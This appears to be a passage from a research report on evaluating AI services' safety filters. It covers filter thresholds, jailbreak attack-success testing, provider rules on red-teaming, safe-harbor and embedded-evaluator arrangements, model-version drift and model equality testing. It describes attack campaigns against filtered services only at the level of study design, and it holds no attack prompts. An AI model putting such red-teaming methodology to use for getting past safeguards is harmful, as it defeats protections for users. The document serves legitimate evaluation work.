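Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.765 to 0.50 cut the number of harmful XSTest prompts answered from 29 to 15. The filter gave these prompts an average harm probability of 0.87, and more of them fell between the two thresholds than AdvBench prompts did. AdvBench prompts averaged 0.98, so almost any threshold caught them, and a tester who used only AdvBench would conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

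These rates count every answer, harmful or not. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found 34 harmful and six safe.

The toxic sentence openings in the Gemini test seem to have had the same effect as AdvBench's prompts. The "few" setting already blocked at least three quarters of the calls, which left few for "some" and "most" to block. Prompts that Gemini's filter rates as having a medium or low probability of harm would better distinguish the three levels.

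### Microsoft's filter at three thresholds

Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested Microsoft's Azure filter on 1,250 prompts that annotators had written about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. They sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with the filter off, had people label the severity of the prompts and responses, and then applied the filter to the stored text. The table shows the results when the filter checked both the prompt and the response. A response counts as useful if it reaches the user, is harmless and is relevant to the prompt.

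| Severity that the filter blocks | Calls blocked | Useful responses | Harmful responses without filter | Harmful responses shown with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25.8% | 71.6% | 0.56% | 0.40% |
| Medium and high | 52.1% | 45.8% | 3.68% | 0.96% |
| Low, medium and high | 70.0% | 27.4% | 11.28% | 2.16% |

The harm rates in the last column rise as the filter gets stricter because Hu and colleagues changed the definition of harm along with the filter. Only high-severity responses count as harmful in the top row, while low-severity ones also count in the bottom row. The rise therefore does not by itself show that users see more harm. The fourth column lists three different rates for the same unfiltered responses, one for each definition. A test across safety levels needs a single definition of harm.

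The changing definition also affects the share of useful responses, but only slightly. That share falls by about 11 percentage points from the top row to the bottom without a filter, compared with 44 points with the filter on. A score that gives full marks to blocked calls would improve even as the service stopped answering most requests.

Hu and colleagues also compared filtering only prompts, only responses, or both. At every threshold, filtering only responses left the most useful answers and filtering both left the fewest. The ranking by harm was less stable. At the medium threshold, 16 harmful responses reached the user when the filter checked only prompts and 30 when it checked only responses. At the strictest threshold, the published rates imply 46 for each.

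The choice of prompts mattered even more than in the Jev study. Checking both prompts and responses at the medium threshold blocked 52.1% of calls that used the annotators' prompts. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of real use through the same setup, it blocked 0.15%.

### Filters that change places

A ranking of safety filters can change with the level of strictness. For *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses and had people sort them into five grades of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict rule counts only benign items as safe, the moderate rule adds low severity, and the loose rule adds both low and medium severity.

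The tests covered several existing filters and general language models, each adjusted to the rule in force. The figures below are F1 scores for prompts, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the filter flags.

| Filter or model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| BingoGuard | 81.8% | 72.5% | 68.3% |
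| WildGuard | 78.8% | 74.4% | 59.2% |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1% | 79.9% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8% | 68.0% | 66.1% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |

Qwen3Guard ranks first under the strict rule and fourth under the loose one, while GPT-5 moves from fifth to second. The rank correlation between the strict and loose columns is only 0.32. A filter that ranks well on a strict test could therefore be a poor choice for a service with looser rules.

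The size of each filter's decline is harder to interpret because the share of unsafe items also falls, from 50% under the strict rule to 25% under the loose one. Half of the items are benign, and the other four grades are equally common. A filter that flags everything would therefore drop from 66.7% to 40% without changing its behaviour. LlamaGuard3's strict score is exactly the same as that filter's. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem because every filter was tested on the same mix.

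Ding and colleagues tested filters rather than complete services, and their data contained no images. Their results show that rankings can change with strictness, but they don't show whether the Retention Scores of VLM services also change with it.

### A test of rankings and attack success

An evaluator would need about eight services to test whether rankings hold at every safety level and whether scores track attack success. With only five, the correlation between two rankings is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if they match perfectly, while with eight a rank correlation of about 0.74 is enough. If too few services have adjustable filters, the evaluator could put the same separate filter around eight models, as Hu and colleagues did with two. This would compare the models more cleanly but would no longer measure the providers' own filters.

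The inputs should include openly harmful requests, harmful requests that are harder to recognise, and harmless requests that resemble them, each with suitable images. Li and colleagues' sentence openings would be a poor choice for current models, which often give harmless responses without a filter. With the filter off, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gave harmful responses to only 3.68% of Hu and colleagues' prompts, although about half of those prompts were harmful. If a current Gemini model did equally well on the toxic openings, and all its other responses had zero toxicity, it would score 1.207 at "none". The scores at all four levels would then fall within 0.046 of the ceiling.

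Safety levels with the same name differ in strictness between providers, so the evaluator should match them by how often they block harmless requests. The Jev study compared its filtering methods at matched rates of 4% and 10%. Its thresholds set to refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts in one part of the data refused 14% in the rest, so the evaluator should choose the levels using one set of harmless requests and report the block rate on a second. The match will be rough for providers that offer only three or four levels.

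If a provider returns safety ratings without blocking, the evaluator can collect one set of responses, with several per input, and use the ratings to work out which ones each safety level would block. Resending a random sample of inputs at each level would show whether these predictions are accurate. For other providers, the evaluator has to send the same inputs at every level, in random order. Either way, the results should include the block rates and two versions of the score, one that gives blocked calls full marks and one that leaves them out. If the two versions rank the services differently, the ranking depends on how blocked calls are scored.

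The attacks have to run separately at each level because an attacker blocked by a filter will try something else. The tests should use the same black-box threat model, number of attempts per request, judge and definition of harm for every service and level. The attacked requests should differ from those used for the score, since shared prompts could create agreement between the two measures. With 100 requests, 50 attempts at each, eight services and four levels, the attacks would take 160,000 calls. They would cost about $1,300 at the price and token counts assumed earlier for Gemini 4 Argon.

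The evaluator must then compare scores with attack success inside each level. Combining the levels can give a badly misleading result, as these invented figures show:

| Service | Score, loose level | ASR, loose level | Score, strict level | ASR, strict level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 40% | 1.15 | 5% |
| B | 0.70 | 45% | 1.18 | 8% |
| C | 0.80 | 50% | 1.20 | 10% |

At both safety levels, the service with the highest score is the easiest to attack. Score and ASR still have a linear correlation of −0.92 across all six pairs of figures, because the strict filter raises every score and lowers every ASR. The correlation is therefore not strong evidence that services with higher scores are harder to attack.

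A claim that rankings stay the same also needs a standard set in advance, such as a rank correlation of at least 0.8 between every pair of levels. Hu and colleagues found that two configurations exposed users to the same 30 harmful responses, but they warn that failing to find a difference does not prove that two configurations are equivalent. With eight services, a measured correlation of 0.8 would still be uncertain, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison on a second set of requests before testing at only one level and applying that ranking to the others.

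## Permission to test and changes in the service

An evaluator who wants to send 160,000 attacks to eight services needs the providers' permission as well as a budget. Paying for an API does not give a customer a general right to attack it, and a provider that objects can close the account during the test.

### What a paying customer may do

OpenAI's rules are the broadest. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They also allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", within limits meant to stop customers from training rival models on the outputs. The policies don't define safety testing, so the line between a permitted benchmark and a forbidden test is unclear. A jailbreak test needs OpenAI's approval however the policies are read. Measuring a Retention Score may need approval too, because its purpose is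 to test safety, even though its inputs are not attacks.

Anthropic's rule depends more on what the tester asks for. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to bypass Claude's guardrails without prior authorization, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". A tester could probably send portraits with ordinary questions. But Li and colleagues used paraphrased requests, and Beyer and colleagues used plain harmful prompts. Both ask for harmful output directly, so these low-effort substitutes for attacks seem to need authorization too.

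The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibits attempts to bypass its protective measures but lets customers choose suitable safety settings. Lowering a filter with Google's own control is therefore different from getting a prompt past an active filter. The May 2024 terms, from the time of Gemini Pro Vision, were a little stricter and permitted customers to lower the settings only "if necessary and appropriate". According to *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Google may make exceptions for scientific work or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, but it decides when to do so.

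A customer who breaks the rules may lose access, though OpenAI lets customers appeal. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their requests, or suspend or close their accounts, but it says a blocked output is not in itself evidence of a violation. A suspension also leaves the data incomplete, and if it comes after the most harmful prompts, the missing responses are not a random sample of the test.

Finishing the test from a second account would make matters worse, since Anthropic forbids customers to use several accounts to avoid detection or get around a ban. OpenAI's services agreement of June 2025 also prohibited customers from circumventing rate limits. Both companies restrict training a new judge on the collected responses. Anthropic requires authorization to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, while OpenAI's ban covers models intended as substitutes for its own.

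Both companies make exceptions. OpenAI may exempt a partner after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards, but the exemption covers only that partner and use. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program can get adjusted safeguards for work that resembles misuse. These programmes could help a security researcher if a filter keeps blocking their legitimate questions, but the policy doesn't present either one as permission to jailbreak Claude.

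### The case for protecting good-faith testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service discourage useful research because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. It asks the companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. The second commitment matters because researchers whose accounts are suspended can't send queries, even if they are safe from being sued.

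Criminals could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, and that companies give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. They considered the companies' own researcher access programmes insufficient. These programmes often provide free API credits, but they reach few people, and the company under test chooses who takes part.

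Providers have reasons to limit testing. A tester's request for help with a crime looks the same as a criminal's, and others can copy a published jailbreak until the provider fixes it. OpenAI has therefore asked outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). These are good arguments for vetting testers and delaying publication, but weaker arguments for requiring an invitation, because a provider that chooses its testers can avoid those most likely to embarrass it.

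### Evaluators inside the companies

Legal protection would not give an outsider more information. Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box audits because of what queries cannot reveal. They want auditors to have access to the weights, documentation, data and results of internal tests. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors work in secure environments under legal agreements.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, when the developer may already have been using it internally for months. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by querying a finished model.

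In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

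The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). The terms vary, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) show.

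| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in set categories. METR may say whether it finds them justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed areas | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
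| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside the company |

According to the announcement quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward). Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

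Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

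Evaluators can also find it hard to publish what they learn in conversation. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research may use information from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report from inside Anthropic, METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the set categories it had described in October. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it. By contrast, anyone can inspect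 the harmful response from a jailbreak test run from outside, but nobody outside can see what caused it.

Embedded evaluators could in principle run gradient attacks on a VLM and read answers that a filter had withheld. However, OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, and none of the four assignments tests how well its public service resists manipulated images. A company choosing between VLM services still has to rely on tests through the API.

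### Access under the EU's code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes something close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted. The code is voluntary, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the EU considers able to pose large-scale risks.

Signatories agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to any chains of thought. They also agree to provide the version with the fewest safety measures, if one exists. An evaluator could use that version to compare the model with and without its protections, which can't be done through API settings.

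The code also bars providers from training on an evaluator's inputs or outputs without permission. They also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the provider's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

These promises cover only evaluators whom the provider selects by criteria it publishes, not every paying customer. The provider can also withhold access to a model it has shown to be as safe as one already assessed. The access is meant for assessing large-scale risks, and the code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A researcher studying whether a service writes ruder text about older faces would probably not be entitled to this access.

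### Retired models and moving names

Even with permission, nobody can now repeat Li and colleagues' tests of the two closed services. Google removed Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision from its developer API on July 12, 2024, though cloud customers could use it for some months longer. OpenAI shut down the preview models that offered GPT-4V through its API on December 6, 2024. Both models were gone from these APIs by the time the paper appeared at AAAI in 2025. Other researchers can check the published scores only against the original responses.

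A provider can also change a model before retiring it. Providers often offer a general name that points to the current version, alongside names for fixed versions. Google introduced names ending in "latest" for some Gemini models in 2025 and promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the version behind them. An evaluator who uses such a name and misses the email could unknowingly combine results from two models in one score.

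The difference between versions can be large. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions that it was supposed to refuse. The March version answered 21% of them and the June version 5%. With a well-known jailbreak added, the shares were 78% and 31%. That summer OpenAI moved the general name "gpt-4" from the March version to the June version, so a test that ran across the change would have mixed results from two versions with very different levels of robustness.

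Naming a fixed version removes this source of error, but the provider can still change its filters, hidden instructions or servers, sometimes by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers that August and September. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so one tester might have seen many faulty answers while another saw none.

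### Randomness with every setting fixed

Two identical calls can also produce different answers when nothing about the service has changed. This can happen even at temperature zero, which should prevent it because the model then always takes the most probable token.

He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens before some diverged. They diverged because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. He rewrote the calculations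 so that they no longer depended on the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers were then the same.

An outsider cannot make this fix on a closed service, so a changed answer to one prompt is very weak evidence that the provider has changed the model. The evaluator has to compare distributions of answers instead.

### A test of whether the model has changed

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a comparison in *Model Equality Testing*. They worried that companies hosting open models might alter them without telling customers, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save money. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the API and several from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source.

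The test first measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which their text matches. It then combines three averages:

D = S_old + S_new − 2 · S_cross

S_old is the average similarity between pairs of answers in the reference set, S_new is the same for the new set, and S_cross is the average similarity between an old answer and a new one. If the model hasn't changed, a new answer should resemble an old one as much as two old ones resemble each other, and D should be close to zero. Suppose old answers match each other at 40% of positions, new answers at 42%, and old and new at only 31%. Then D is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.31, or 0.20. D estimates the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

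The tester still needs to know whether 0.20 is more than chance would produce. To find out, the tester can mix the old and new answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute D again. After 1,000 such shuffles, the tester reports a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are 0.20 or more. If the model hasn't changed, the tester will wrongly report a change about one time in 20.

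The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations Gao and colleagues tried, with an average of ten samples per prompt. A tester with 25 prompts would therefore need about 250 calls, 3% of the 8,000 in one configuration of Li and colleagues' image test. Gao and colleagues also ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's released weights.

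The tester has no trusted copy of a closed model, so they have to collect the reference answers from the API on the first day of the evaluation. Later comparisons can show that the service has changed since then, but not whether it was originally running the advertised model. Since 77.4% is a median, the test misses some kinds of change more often than that figure suggests, and a negative result doesn't prove that the service stayed the same.

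Repeated checks need a stricter threshold than a single check. Twelve monthly tests of an unchanged service, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Lowering each test's chance of a false alarm to 0.4% keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year under 5%.

The choice of prompts determines which changes the test can detect. Gao and colleagues worked with text, but an evaluator of a VLM should add images, since a provider might change how the service processes images without affecting its answers to text. Harmless prompts alone would also miss a change to a filter that blocks only harmful content. A sample of prompts from the robustness test would detect such a change, provided that the tester counts blocked calls as a separate kind of answer in the comparison.

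A positive result shows only that the answers differ. The provider may have made the service safer, less safe or just wordier. To find out which, the evaluator has to repeat part of the robustness test and compare the failure rates.

### What to record

An evaluator can't recover missing details after a provider retires the model, so the program that makes the calls should save them at the time.

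| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model name requested, and any version identifier in the reply | A general name may lead to a new version during the test |
| Date and time of every call | Lets others match odd results to an update or a fault |
| Region and access route, such as a developer API or a cloud platform | Servers, filters and default settings can differ |
| Every safety setting, including those left at the default | Providers have changed their defaults |
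| System prompt, temperature, token limit and other parameters | Each can change the answer |
| The exact image file and prompt, with their order and repeat number | Resizing or recompressing an image changes its pixels |
| The raw response, before any trimming or scoring | Others can rate it with a different judge |
| Error codes, empty replies, safety ratings and retries | Blocked calls and network faults need different treatment |
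| The judge's version, instructions and ratings | A change in the judge can look like a change in the service |

Recording the region is useful even when the provider uses one model name worldwide. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and bugs in 2025 affected them at different rates. If two evaluators get different results in the same week, the access route and region may help explain the difference.

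Some raw responses will contain material too dangerous to publish. The evaluator can restrict access to these and release the ratings, error codes and harmless responses, along with a cryptographic hash of each withheld file. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and a later reviewer can use it to confirm that nobody has altered the file.

The conditions of access belong in the record too, because they affect which tests the evaluator could run. Transluce plans to report what access it requested from OpenAI, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. An outsider with an ordinary account can keep a similar record by saving the terms in force at the time, any authorization from the provider, and every warning or suspension, and by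 noting how many planned calls each warning or suspension prevented.
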